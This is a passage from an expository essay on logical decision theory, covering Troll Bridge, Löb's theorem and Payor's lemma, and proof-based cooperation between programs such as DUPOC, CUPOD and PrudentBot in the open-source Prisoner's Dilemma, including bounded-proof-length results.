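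After further discussion, he conceded that it can be sensible to expect more mistakes from yourself after a move that you have independent reasons to think is bad. The reasoning is circular only if you think the move is bad because you expect to play badly after it, and you expect to play badly because you think the move is bad. He also conceded that the proof-based agent's reasoning might be sensible in this way, since the agent never takes risks and so would cross only if something had gone wrong. The probabilistic agent is different because it could cross as a calculated risk, and its only reason to regard crossing as stupid is the Löbian proof itself.

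This division seems right. Demanding proof before crossing a dangerous bridge is a policy, perhaps an overcautious one, and the stream is its downside. The probabilistic agent, however, fails to carry out its own policy of weighing risks.

Demski compares the problem to the Smoking Lesion, a standard example in decision theory in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, and on the usual account it advises against smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Most people think this is a mistake, since giving up smoking doesn't remove the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency takes the place of the lesion. The agent avoids crossing because crossing would be evidence that S is inconsistent, even though staying off the bridge doesn't make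 S consistent.

Both kinds of agent evaluate an action by adding "I take this action" to what they know and seeing what follows. This works well for learning from an action that someone has already taken, but deciding what to do requires a counterfactual, a statement of what *would* happen if the agent acted differently. In the five-and-ten problem, the material conditional "if I take ten, I get $0" is true, but the counterfactual "if I took ten, I would get $0" is false, because the offer pays $10 to anyone who takes ten. DIMCID makes the same mistake with CooperateBot, which would still have cooperated if DIMCID had.

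So the mistake is reading a material "if" as a counterfactual. This diagnosis is more controversial in Troll Bridge, because some defenders of proof-based agents accept that an agent can, in a sense, control whether S is consistent. Demski regards this as the crux of the disagreement. The claim is hard to accept, because whether S is consistent depends on its axioms and rules, which are the same whether or not the agent crosses. If we hold them fixed, an agent that crossed would get 10.

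### What could replace "if"?

For banknotes, the textbook method gives the right counterfactual. We put "ten" into the terms of the offer as the action and read off $10. This works because the offer depends only on what the agent takes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with open source code, the opponent's action may depend on the agent's program. Suppose DUPOC plays its copy, and we ask what would happen if it defected. This could mean changing only its final action or changing its program. If we change only the action, the copy still cooperates, and DUPOC seems to get 3 by defecting. If we change the program so that it defects, the copy no longer finds a proof of cooperation, and both get 1.

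We could also ask what would follow if the same program, with the same code, had returned a different answer. But the program's answer is a mathematical consequence of its code, so supposing a different answer means supposing that a false statement of arithmetic is true. S can prove anything from a statement it can refute. A material conditional with such a statement as its condition is true whatever its conclusion, so we can't use it to answer the question.

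Demski proposes that agents learn counterfactuals from experience. An agent that had safely crossed many similar bridges would expect to cross this one safely, even if S proved otherwise. Demski thinks any solution must somehow let an agent's expectations differ from what S proves, because an agent whose expectations always follow S's proofs will refuse to cross.

One reader worried about an agent that can ignore a proof that its expectations are wrong, and suggested a troll that punishes agents for doing so. Demski replied that proposing such a troll assumes the point at issue, because the troll treats every departure from S's conditionals as a bad reason. He also noted that the learned expectations need to conflict with S only about actions the agent doesn't take. Its prediction about an action it does take has to match what happens.

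The same reader suggested that the agent could stop thinking. It knows that it is generally sensible, so it expects to be fine on the bridge, and it should cross before it works out the proof that stops it. Demski objected that the agent would have to know in advance which lines of thought to avoid. Early conclusions are often bad, so an agent that stops very soon will make other mistakes. The Löbian proof is also short, so the agent may already have found it by the time it considers whether to stop.

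## When no self-fulfilling proof is available

Löb's theorem determines the outcome of a match when proving that outcome would bring it about. It doesn't determine the outcome when DUPOC(*k*) plays CUPOD(*k*). DUPOC cooperates only if it proves that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD defects only if it proves that DUPOC defects.

If S has a short proof that CUPOD cooperates, DUPOC finds it and cooperates. For the statement to be self-fulfilling, DUPOC's cooperation would have to make CUPOD cooperate too. But CUPOD cooperates only when its own search fails, and proving in S that it fails requires ruling out a proof of the false statement "DUPOC defects". In general, this can't be done in S without assuming that S is consistent. The same problem arises if S has a short proof that DUPOC defects. CUPOD finds it and defects, but DUPOC defects only if its own search fails.

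Soundness excludes one of the four outcomes, because DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it. That leaves three:

| DUPOC's search | CUPOD's search | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | Both cooperate |
| Fails | Succeeds | Both defect |
| Fails | Fails | DUPOC defects, CUPOD cooperates |

Critch and colleagues conjectured that for large *k* both searches fail, and listed the match as an open problem.

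For versions of the two programs without a length limit, the levels used for modal agents give the conjectured outcome. At level 0 everything is provable, so DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects. At level 1 and every higher level, each program looks for a proof of a statement that is false at level 0, so both searches fail.

This calculation doesn't apply to programs with budgets. Without a limit, PA has no proof that CUPOD cooperates. With a budget, if CUPOD's search fails, S can prove that it fails by checking every string of at most *k* symbols. That proof is far longer than *k* symbols, so DUPOC won't find it. But S might have a shorter proof of the same fact, and if one fits into *k* symbols, both programs cooperate.

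### An argument from symmetry

If we swap C and D everywhere in DUPOC's code, we get CUPOD's code. The two programs therefore seem to mirror each other, so they should choose opposite actions. Since DUPOC can't cooperate while CUPOD defects, DUPOC must defect and CUPOD must cooperate.

Critch and colleagues found a gap in this argument. The exchange swaps the letters in the two programs, but not in the proof checker that both use. Arithmetic has to represent the actions as numbers, and numbers are not interchangeable. In the standard character code, for example, C is 67 and D is 68. Exchanging the two numbers in the line 67 + 1 = 68 gives 68 + 1 = 67, which is false. The programs' own code numbers also differ. A proof of *k* symbols about one program might have a counterpart of *k* + 1 symbols about the other, or no counterpart at all, so one search could succeed while the other failed.

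### Exchanging the actions inside a proof

Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by choosing a proof system in which the exchange works exactly. They formalised this system, PA with a constant for each action, in Lean. Its extra axiom doesn't specify which constant is 0 and which is 1, and S also includes the same axiom with the constants exchanged.

Exchanging the two constants in every line of a proof in S gives another proof in S. PA's axioms don't mention the constants, so they stay the same. The exchanged version of the extra axiom is also an axiom. The rules of logic are the same for all constants, so every step remains valid. The proof's length doesn't change, because each constant counts as one symbol. A sentence therefore has a proof of at most *k* symbols exactly when the exchanged sentence does.

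The exchange also has to work for the names of programs. If S referred to each program by an ordinary numeral, the exchange would leave the numerals unchanged and turn "CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC" into "CUPOD defects against DUPOC", but the argument needs "DUPOC defects against CUPOD". Duclaux and colleagues therefore put the constants into the names. They describe each program as the result of filling in the two actions in whichever of the two programs has the smaller code number. One name lists the constants in one order and the other in the opposite order, so exchanging the constants turns each name into the other.

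The outcome then follows in a few steps:

1. DUPOC(*k*) searches for a proof of "CUPOD(*k*) cooperates with DUPOC(*k*)".
2. The exchange turns this sentence into "DUPOC(*k*) defects against CUPOD(*k*)", which is what CUPOD(*k*) searches for.
3. One sentence has a proof of at most *k* symbols exactly when the other does, so both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect although DUPOC had found a proof that it cooperates. S is sound, so this can't happen.
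5. Both searches therefore fail. DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

This holds at every budget, because the argument compares the lengths of proofs without estimating them. DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0. Each program searched for a proof of a true statement about the other, and neither found one. DUPOC is therefore a better reply to CUPOD than CooperateBot, which gets 2.

The method applies to other programs and their mirror images. Swapping cooperation and defection in both programs of any match also swaps them in the outcome, so the mutual cooperation of two DUPOCs implies the mutual defection of two CUPODs, without a second use of Löb's theorem. The mirror image of CIMCIC is DIMDID, which defects if it proves that its own defection implies its opponent's. A program and its mirror image always choose opposite actions, and CIMCIC is unexploitable, so CIMCIC defects against DIMDID and DIMDID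 cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues proved all this only for their own system. Critch and colleagues had asked about an unspecified extension of PA, and in another system a difference of a few symbols between mirror-image proofs could in principle change the outcome. The result relies heavily on the choice of system, though the choice is reasonable because nothing in the game depends on which action has the number 0.

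The two budgets also have to be equal. If DUPOC has budget *m* and CUPOD has budget *n*, the exchange produces a different match, between CUPOD(*m*) and DUPOC(*n*). Very unequal budgets change the outcome. Suppose *m* is greater than 2<sup>n</sup>. Any sentence about DUPOC(*m*) contains the numeral for *m*, which has more than *n* digits, so CUPOD(*n*) can't prove anything about its opponent and therefore cooperates. S has a short proof of this, so for large *m* DUPOC finds it and cooperates too. If CUPOD has the much larger budget, it can prove in the same way that DUPOC will find no proof and defect, so both defect.

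### Statements that are true because a search fails

The exchange settles few matches because most opponents are not mirror images of each other. The general difficulty is that a statement may be true only because some other search fails, and the shortest proof of that failure in S may be long.

Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that S does not always have a proof of at most *k* symbols that a search with budget *k* fails. When AntiBot plays its copy, it searches for a proof of at most *k* symbols that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

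1. Suppose S had a proof of at most *k* symbols that AntiBot defects. AntiBot would find it and cooperate, so S would have proved a falsehood.
2. S is sound, so no such proof exists. The search fails and AntiBot defects.
3. "AntiBot defects" is therefore true, but has no proof of at most *k* symbols.
4. If S could always prove within *k* symbols that a failed search with budget *k* leads to the default action, it could prove within *k* symbols that AntiBot defects. Step 3 rules this out.

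AntiBot's code makes "AntiBot defects" equivalent to "this sentence has no proof of at most *k* symbols", so "AntiBot defects" is a version of Gödel's sentence with a limit on proof length. Unlike Gödel's sentence, it is provable in S, but only by a proof longer than *k* symbols.

AntiBot shows that some failures require long proofs, but not which ones or how long the proofs must be. This matters for less contrived matches, such as DUPOC against CupodTrollBot. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly that of CUPOD(*k*), defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise.

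Against DUPOC(*k*), CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that DUPOC and CUPOD have the same code. They don't, so it finds no proof and cooperates, whatever its budget. DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove, within its own budget of *k* symbols, that CupodTrollBot cooperates. S can easily prove that DUPOC and CUPOD have different code. But CupodTrollBot's action depends on whether S has a proof that their code is the same, so S must prove that it has no such proof.

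### How long is a proof of consistency?

A proof that DUPOC and CUPOD have the same code would contradict the easy proof that they don't. S could therefore rule out such a proof if it could prove that no proof of a contradiction in S has up to about *k* symbols. S can prove the finite consistency statement ¬□<sub>n</sub>(0 = 1) for each given number *n*, but the number of symbols this takes matters here.

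If DUPOC does cooperate with CupodTrollBot, S must have a fairly short proof of such a statement:

1. Suppose DUPOC finds a proof of at most *k* symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates.
2. CupodTrollBot cooperates only if its search fails. A few more lines therefore prove that S has no proof, within *k* symbols, that DUPOC and CUPOD have the same code.
3. From a contradiction, S could prove this or any other falsehood in a few lines. So S can conclude that it has no contradiction of up to *n* symbols, where *n* is slightly smaller than *k*.

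"Slightly" means by a multiple of log *k*, which leaves room for the extra lines. The whole proof in S is longer than *k* by at most a multiple of (log *k*)². So if DUPOC finds the proof it needs, S proves its own consistency up to *n* symbols in a proof of about *n* symbols. Conversely, if S could prove its consistency up to *n* symbols in *n*/2 symbols for every large *n*, the remaining lines would also fit within DUPOC's budget, and DUPOC would cooperate. A proof of *n*² symbols would be too long, because DUPOC has the same budget as the search whose failure it must prove.

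In 1979, the logician Harvey Friedman asked how long these proofs are. Pudlák (2016) recounts in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* that Friedman proved they need at least *n*<sup>ε</sup> symbols for some positive number ε, and asked whether a polynomial number is enough. Pudlák's 1986 paper showed that it is for a wide class of theories. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) states both bounds for PA itself.

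The lower bound uses a sentence, δ, like AntiBot's. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) describes it as "I have no T-proof of length ≤ *m*", where T is the theory in question, here S. If δ had a proof of at most *m* symbols, S could check that proof and so prove that it exists, which refutes δ. The resulting contradiction would have at most *n* symbols, where *n* is some power of *m*. S can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that δ is true if S has no contradiction of up to *n* symbols. A very short proof of this consistency statement would therefore give a proof of δ with at most *m* symbols, which can't exist if S is consistent. So the consistency proof needs roughly *m* symbols, and *m* is a root of *n*.

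Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from this bound. If S proved its own consistency for all *n* at once, it could prove each finite consistency statement by filling in the numeral for *n*. That would take only a constant multiple of log *n* symbols, which is less than *n*<sup>ε</sup> for large *n*.

For our match, though, the bound is weak. If checking a proof of *m* symbols takes *m*<sup>16</sup> symbols, as in the bound that Duclaux and colleagues proved, then *m* is the 16th root of *n*. For *n* = 10¹², *m* is about six, ignoring constants, but the numeral for *n* alone has 40 binary digits.

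For the upper bound, *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) notes that checking every possible proof would take too long, because the number of proofs grows exponentially with *n*. The polynomial proofs instead use a partial definition of truth, which covers only sentences up to a given length. S can then prove that every line of a proof with at most *n* symbols is true, so the last line isn't 0 = 1. This is the usual argument that PA is consistent, limited to proofs of a certain length.

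Pudlák reports sharper bounds for proof systems with a rule that lets a proof name an object after showing that such an object exists. In these systems, the proofs need at least a constant times *n*/(log *n*)² symbols, and for some theories with finitely many axioms, a constant times *n* is enough. At *n* = 10¹² and with a constant of 1, the lower bound is about 630 million symbols. Even these bounds therefore allow the proofs to be shorter or longer than *n* symbols. The upper bound also doesn't cover PA, which has infinitely many axioms.

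The answer may also depend on the format we use to write proofs. Pudlák remarks that the choice between standard formats makes little difference, because translating a proof from one to another lengthens it only polynomially. That is good enough for most questions about proof length, but not for this one, because a translation that turned *n* symbols into *n*² would make the proof too long for DUPOC. Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that settles the question for their system.

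Now suppose DUPOC plays against CUPOD in another system S and finds a proof that CUPOD cooperates. CUPOD cooperates only if S has no proof, within *k* symbols, that DUPOC defects. The three steps above then apply again, and S proves its own consistency up to *n* symbols in about *n* symbols. The same is true if CUPOD finds a proof that DUPOC defects. So in any sound system that meets the efficiency assumptions of the bounded theorem but has no such consistency proofs for large *n*, both searches fail for large *k*, and the 2022 conjecture is correct. The exchange of actions gives this result without assuming anything about consistency proofs, but only in a system built for it.

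### Which matches remain open

Duclaux and colleagues studied twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program paired with a copy of itself. They determined the outcome for 69 of these pairs when budgets are large. In the other nine, the outcome depends on whether the budget is large enough to fit a proof that some search fails. Finding a proof that short would show that S can prove its own consistency up to *n* in about *n* symbols. All nine involve DUPOC or CIMCIC, the two programs in the collection that cooperate only after finding a proof.

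| Program | Opponents against which the outcome is open |
|---|---|
| **DUPOC** | DBot, EBot, CupodTrollBot, DIMDID |
| **CIMCIC** | DBot, EBot, CupodTrollBot, DupocTrollBot, CUPOD |

DBot runs its opponent's code against DefectBot and does the opposite of what that code does. DUPOC defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DUPOC. To prove that DBot cooperates, DUPOC has to prove that its own proof search fails against DefectBot. EBot begins with the same test and then runs others. DupocTrollBot defects only if it proves that its opponent is DUPOC(*k*).

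For their main results, Duclaux and colleagues assume that the required proofs don't fit, which they label a convention. DUPOC or CIMCIC then defects in all nine matches while its opponent cooperates.

Two of the nine matches, CUPOD against CIMCIC and DUPOC against DIMDID, are the same problem with the actions exchanged, so an answer to either gives the answer to the other. CUPOD against CIMCIC was also on the 2022 list of open problems. Because CUPOD never exploits its opponent, Critch and colleagues could rule out the case in which CUPOD defects and CIMCIC cooperates, but they ruled out no other outcome.

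To see what CIMCIC has to prove in this match, let φ be "CIMCIC(*k*) defects against CUPOD(*k*)". CUPOD defects exactly when S has a proof of φ with at most *k* symbols. CIMCIC's conditional, "if CIMCIC cooperates, CUPOD cooperates", therefore amounts to

□<sub>k</sub>φ → φ.

This is true because S is sound, and S can prove it for each *k* by a long calculation. CIMCIC cooperates if S also has a proof that fits into *k* symbols. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, S can't have a single proof that covers all large *k*. If it did, S would prove φ for all large *k*, so CIMCIC would defect. But CIMCIC would also have found a short proof of its conditional and cooperated, which is a contradiction. Any proof that CIMCIC finds must therefore use the specific value of *k*.

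Duclaux and colleagues proved that, for large *k*, one of these must happen:

- CIMCIC finds a proof of its conditional, and both programs cooperate.
- CIMCIC finds no proof, but CUPOD proves that CIMCIC defects, and both defect.
- Neither search succeeds, so CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

These are the three outcomes that Critch and colleagues had left open, but now we know what each depends on. Mutual defection would occur only if the shortest proof that CIMCIC defects barely fitted into CUPOD's budget. A few more lines turn such a proof into a proof of CIMCIC's conditional, and if the longer proof also fitted into *k* symbols, CIMCIC would cooperate.

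DUPOC against DIMCID, also on the 2022 list, turned out to be much easier. DIMCID defects against every opponent when its budget is large enough, so DUPOC has no proof that DIMCID cooperates, and both defect. Critch and colleagues had thought this problem was very similar to CUPOD against CIMCIC, which is understandable because they believed DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot.

Their list also includes a game with a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. They ask for a program that cooperates if it can prove mutual cooperation, defects if it can prove only mutual defection, and otherwise encroaches. This program should reach mutual defection with an opponent that defects if it can prove defection and otherwise encroaches. To do so, the opponent has to prove that the program's first search fails, which is the same difficulty as before. Duclaux and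 colleagues consider only two actions.

### PrudentBot with a budget

Critch and colleagues also asked whether PrudentBot has a bounded version, and Duclaux and colleagues wrote one. Their version cooperates if it proves, in at most *k* symbols each, that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Both searches use S.

When this program plays its copy, the second search must find a proof that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot does defect there, but only because its search finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Cooperation between two copies therefore depends on whether a proof of that failure fits into *k* symbols. The table gives some of the outcomes for large budgets, with PrudentBot's action first.

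| PrudentBot's opponent | If the proof doesn't fit | If the proof fits |
|---|---|---|
| **Its copy** | D, D | C, C |
| **DUPOC** | D, D | C, C |
| **CIMCIC** | D, D | C, C |
| **CUPOD** | D, C | D, D |
| **CooperateBot** | D, C | D, C |
| **DefectBot** | D, D | D, D |

If the proof doesn't fit, PrudentBot defects against all 14 programs that Duclaux and colleagues tested it on, including itself. It would be unexploitable, like DefectBot, but a poor substitute for the original PrudentBot, which was meant to cooperate with FairBot and with its own copy while exploiting CooperateBot.

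The original avoids the problem by using PA+1 for its second check. Duclaux and colleagues write that programs with budgets have no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget. That seems too pessimistic, because a program can search for short proofs in a stronger system as easily as in S. Suppose the second search uses S plus the axiom "S is consistent", with the same budget *k*:

1. S proves that DefectBot defects. If S also had a proof that DefectBot cooperates, it would be inconsistent. The stronger system can therefore prove, for all *k* at once, that PrudentBot finds no such proof and defects against DefectBot.
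2. For a particular *k*, this proof has a fixed length plus a constant times log *k*, so it fits into the budget when *k* is large. S can verify this, so S proves that the second search succeeds against PrudentBot's copy.
3. The two copies then cooperate if S has a proof of at most *k* symbols that they do. This makes their cooperation self-fulfilling, and by the bounded version of Löb's theorem they cooperate for large *k*.

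This version still defects against CooperateBot, because the stronger system is sound and so cannot prove that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. The question of whether two bounded PrudentBots cooperate is therefore open only if they use S for both checks.

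## Simpler arguments and less certain reasoners

Löb's theorem explains why two DUPOCs cooperate, but its proof relies on Ψ, a sentence with no obvious connection to either program. Critch and colleagues find this unsatisfying. They conjecture that the proof itself could be self-referential instead. Suppose that ⊢ □φ → φ, as in Löb's theorem. The proof they hope for has four steps:

1. This is a proof of φ.
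2. So □φ.
3. By assumption, □φ → φ.
4. So φ.

A proof can describe its own code number by the same trick that Quine's sentence uses, but step 1 also has to establish that the proof is valid. Checking this line by line would take at least one line for every line of the proof, including step 1's own lines and the three steps that follow. No finite proof is long enough for that, so step 1 needs a shortcut.

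Critch returned to the problem in a November 2022 post, *Open technical problem*. He wants the new proof mainly because it would be easier to understand, since people are used to documents that refer to themselves but rarely meet sentences that do. He notes that Löb's theorem can be used to construct such a proof. The difficulty is constructing one without relying on the usual proof of the theorem, which he thought he could do in about three months. Another of his posts, *Löb's Lemma*, separates the part of the usual proof that needs the assumption □φ → φ from the part that doesn't. This makes the proof easier to follow, but it still uses Ψ. The original problem appears to be open.

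Any proof of Löb's theorem must use self-reference somewhere, because the theorem doesn't follow from the derivability conditions alone. If we read □φ as φ, all three conditions still hold, but □φ → φ becomes φ → φ, which is true for every φ and so can't establish φ. The diagonal lemma rules out this reading.

### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a similar result that does follow from the derivability conditions. Critch published it in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. For any sentence φ:

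**if ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → φ, then ⊢ φ.**

Löb's theorem assumes that a proof of φ would make φ true. Payor's lemma assumes that a proof of *the implication* □φ → φ would make φ true. The whole proof takes six lines:

1. ⊢ φ → (□φ → φ). This is a tautology, since a true statement follows from anything.
2. ⊢ □φ → □(□φ → φ). By D1 and D2 from line 1.
3. ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → φ. This is the hypothesis.
4. ⊢ □φ → φ. From lines 2 and 3.
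5. ⊢ □(□φ → φ). By D1 from line 4.
6. ⊢ φ. From lines 5 and 3.

The proof uses neither D3 nor a fixed point. Kumar (2023) points out in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* that it therefore works even in K, the weakest of the standard modal logics.

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains the lemma using a group of people. Let φ be "everyone in the group cooperates", and call the group trustworthy if everyone would cooperate if their cooperation were provable. The lemma's hypothesis is that the group cooperates if it is provably trustworthy. Lines 1 to 4 of the proof show that the group is trustworthy, line 5 shows that it is provably trustworthy, and line 6 shows that it cooperates.

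### Programs that suit the lemma

Suppose three programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma for three players, and let E be "all three cooperate". Each program cooperates exactly when S proves □E → E. If S proves this, all three cooperate, so ⊢ □(□E → E) → E. By Payor's lemma, ⊢ E. Line 4 of the lemma's proof is the theorem each program searches for.

The programs can also use different proof systems, as long as each system extends PA. In that case, □E means that *all three* systems prove E, and each program looks for a proof of □E → E in its own system. This combined □ still meets D1 and D2, so the lemma applies.

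Three programs that each look for a proof that the other two cooperate would also cooperate, but the argument is longer. Critch estimates that it takes about 18 lines, compared with 6. His count includes the proof of Löb's theorem, which we only need to prove once.

Readers of his post noticed that a program would cooperate if it could prove that E has no proof, because □E → E follows from that. This is harmless when all three programs use the same sound S. By Löb's theorem, S proves □E → E only if it proves E, so no program cooperates unless they all do. Payor's lemma shows that the group cooperates, but this argument that nobody can exploit the group still uses Löb's theorem.

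When the players use different systems, this oddity can lead a program to cooperate with a defector. Suppose one program uses PA+1, another uses PA, and the third player is DefectBot. PA refutes E. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, and therefore that PA doesn't prove E. PA+1 thus proves that the three systems don't all prove E, which implies □E → E. The first program therefore cooperates, even though DefectBot never will. The group's cooperation is exploitable for some choices of systems, although Critch describes it as unexploitable.

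### Why FairBot still needs Löb's theorem

Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". Their code gives ⊢ □φ → φ, which is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem. Payor's lemma would instead require that a proof of □φ → φ makes them cooperate. But a FairBot searches only for a proof that its opponent cooperates, so we would have to get from □(□φ → φ) to □φ, which requires the formal version of Löb's theorem.

In the other direction, line 4 above derives Löb's hypothesis from Payor's. Given Löb's theorem, the two hypotheses are equivalent, because each holds exactly when ⊢ φ. Payor's lemma is easier to prove because its hypothesis gives us more to start with.

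We can rewrite FairBot so that the lemma's argument applies. A reply to Critch's post describes a program that cooperates exactly when S proves "if S proves that I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". Suppose two such programs meet, possibly with different code, and let A and B be the statements that the first and the second cooperate:

1. A proof of A can be extended to a proof of □B → A, which is what the second program looks for. So ⊢ □A → B.
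2. This is what the first program looks for, so it finds a proof and cooperates.
3. The same argument with A and B exchanged shows that the second program cooperates.

The rewritten program is also unexploitable. If it cooperates, S has a proof of □A → B. By checking that proof, S can prove A, then □A, and therefore B. Since S is sound, the opponent cooperates. The reply strengthens this to ⊢ A ↔ □B, so the new program follows FairBot's rule: it cooperates exactly when S proves that the opponent cooperates with it.

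### A limit on proof length

Another reply to the post sketches a bounded version, with one limit for short proofs and another for long ones, but without calculations. The details are not hard to fill in for the group. Let E[k] be the statement "all the programs with budget *k* cooperate", and let each program search up to *k* symbols for a proof of □<sub>g(k)</sub>E[k] → E[k], where *g*(*k*) is smaller than *k*.

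1. We can extend any proof of E[k] with at most *g*(*k*) symbols to a proof of this conditional by adding a few lines. If the result fits into *k* symbols, every program finds a proof and cooperates.
2. So S proves the conditional for all large *k* at once.
3. Applying that general proof to a particular *k* takes a fixed number of symbols plus a constant times log *k*. For large *k* this fits within the budget, so the programs cooperate.

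Unlike the bounded version of Löb's theorem, this argument doesn't require checking a proof inside S. It therefore doesn't matter how much work checking takes, which Duclaux and colleagues could bound only by a 16th power.

The difficulty is keeping the programs safe from defectors. If one member of the group is DefectBot, E[k] is false, and the conditional amounts to "E[k] has no proof of at most *g*(*k*) symbols". Suppose *g*(*k*) is (log *k*)². PA can prove its own consistency up to *n* symbols with a proof whose length is polynomial in *n*, so for large *k* a program based on PA can prove the conditional within its budget and then cooperates with DefectBot. If *g*(*k*) is *k*/2, the outcome depends on whether S can prove its consistency up to about *k*/2 symbols in *k* symbols. Nearly the same question left DUPOC's match with CupodTrollBot open.

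The rewritten FairBot can avoid the danger if it searches up to *k* symbols for a proof of "if S has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) symbols that I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates", where *g*(*k*) is large enough to allow for checking a proof of *k* symbols. Whenever the program cooperates, the "if" part is true, so by soundness the opponent cooperates too. (A similar program in the replies allows only a fixed number of extra steps, which seems too few for such a check.) But *g*(*k*) is now greater than *k*, so step 1 of the short argument no longer fits within the limit, and we still need the bounded version of Löb's theorem to show that two copies cooperate.

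### Beliefs that fall short of proof

Most beliefs are uncertain, so suppose we replace □φ with B(φ), meaning that a reasoner gives φ a probability above some threshold *c*, such as 0.9. Löb's theorem then fails. Someone who gives "it will snow here in July" a probability of 0.01 knows that she doesn't believe it, so she can be almost certain of "if I believe that it will snow, it will" without any reason to expect snow.

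Löb's proof fails at D2. If "if *a* then *b*" and *a* each have a probability above 0.9, we can conclude only that *b* has a probability above 0.8. In general, the threshold falls from *c* to 2*c* − 1, and it falls again each time we use D2. Payor's proof uses D2 only at line 2, to get from φ to □φ → φ. Since φ implies □φ → φ, the probability of □φ → φ is at least that of φ, so the threshold doesn't fall.

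Abram Demski used this observation in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023). He needs only two rules:

- If ⊢ *a*, then S proves that *a* has probability 1.
- If ⊢ *a* → *b*, then S proves that *b* is at least as probable as *a*.

With these rules, the six lines show that if ⊢ B(B(φ) → φ) → φ, then ⊢ φ.

Demski wasn't sure that the rules stay consistent if we add two more that any theory of probability should have. One gives refutable sentences probability 0, and the other relates the probabilities of "*a* and *b*" and "*a* or *b*" to those of *a* and *b*. He worried that S can then form sentences about their own probability, such as "this sentence has a probability below one half".

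A construction in stages shows that the four rules are at least consistent. The first stage can assign any probabilities. Each later stage gives probability 1 to every sentence that was true at the stage before, and 0 to the rest. The sentence about one half alternates between true and false. But anything we derive by applying the rules *n* times in succession is true at every stage after the *n*th, so we can never derive a contradiction. This doesn't show that the rules suit an uncertain reasoner, because every probability after the first stage is 0 or 1.

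Kumar tried to prove the lemma in Paul Christiano's 2012 logic of self-referential probability, which is known to be consistent. He assumed that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when it is provable. Demski objected that this is false in Christiano's logic, where "this sentence has a probability below 1" gets probability 1 but is neither true nor provable. Kumar has since added a note calling the framing of his post "somewhat confused", though he stands by some of its intuitions. One is that members of a group can have different standards of evidence. If their thresholds are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, they can all cooperate once the evidence meets the strictest.

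In *Comparing Payor and Löb* (2025), Demski explained why he still wants a probabilistic version. Someone confident that both PA and PA+1 are sound shouldn't care much which she uses, but the choice can determine whether programs that rely on Löb's theorem cooperate, as it did for PrudentBot's second check. He had not yet found a general way for uncertain agents to make decisions using Payor's lemma. The LessWrong wiki entry *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic generalisation only as a possibility.

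### A DUPOC that rolls dice

Critch and colleagues introduce chance differently, by making the programs' actions random. Their randomised DUPOC has a budget *k* and a probability *q*. It searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability *q*. Otherwise it defects.

Let p[k] be the statement "the randomised DUPOC cooperates with its copy with probability at least *q*". As with the ordinary DUPOC, a proof of p[k] within the budget would make p[k] true, so the bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that each copy cooperates with probability *q* when *k* is large.

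How often both cooperate depends on how their random numbers are related. At *q* = 0.9, each copy defects 10% of the time, so at least one defects with probability at most 0.2. Both therefore cooperate with probability at least 0.8, or 2*q* − 1 in general. If their random numbers are independent, both cooperate with probability *q*², or 0.81.

| Random numbers at *q* = 0.9 | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Both defect |
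|---|---|---|---|
| **The copies never defect together** | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| **Independent** | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| **The copies always act alike** | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

Each player gets 1.9 points on average in all three cases. With the payoffs used here, a player gets 2 points if the other cooperates and 1 more for defecting, so the average depends only on how often each player cooperates.

An opponent can exploit the randomised DUPOC only to a limited extent. If the opponent cooperates with probability below *q*, the program finds no proof and always defects, so the opponent gets at most 1. If the opponent cooperates with probability *r* ≥ *q*, it gets at most 2*q* + 1 − *r*. This limit is highest when *r* = *q*. For *q* = 0.9 it is then 1.9, which is no more than a copy of the program would get.

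Critch and colleagues use this example to argue that their results don't depend on the rigidity of logic. The example supports that claim for actions but not for beliefs, because the program may choose its action at random but won't cooperate without an exact proof about the opponent's probabilities.

### An affidavit between institutions

Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations could use the direct argument from the start of this section. Each organisation first adopts a policy like DUPOC's, to cooperate once it concludes that the other will. Representatives then inspect the other organisation's policies, culture and staff. Finally, both sign a "cooperative affidavit", which has the inspection records attached and makes this argument:

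1. This document and the records are a self-fulfilling prediction that both organisations will cooperate.
2. Members of both can read and understand them, so they can tell that the other organisation will cooperate.
3. Each organisation's policy is to cooperate once it concludes this.
4. So both will cooperate.

The affidavit is not a contract and contains no penalties. It is meant only to trigger policies that both organisations already have.

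The weak point is step 2, because people can understand a prediction without believing it. The staff will be right either way, since both organisations cooperate if the staff find the affidavit convincing and neither does if they don't. The outcome for two DUPOCs with large budgets can't go either way, because the rules of S determine which proofs exist. The affidavit would need a standard of evidence that both organisations are bound to accept.

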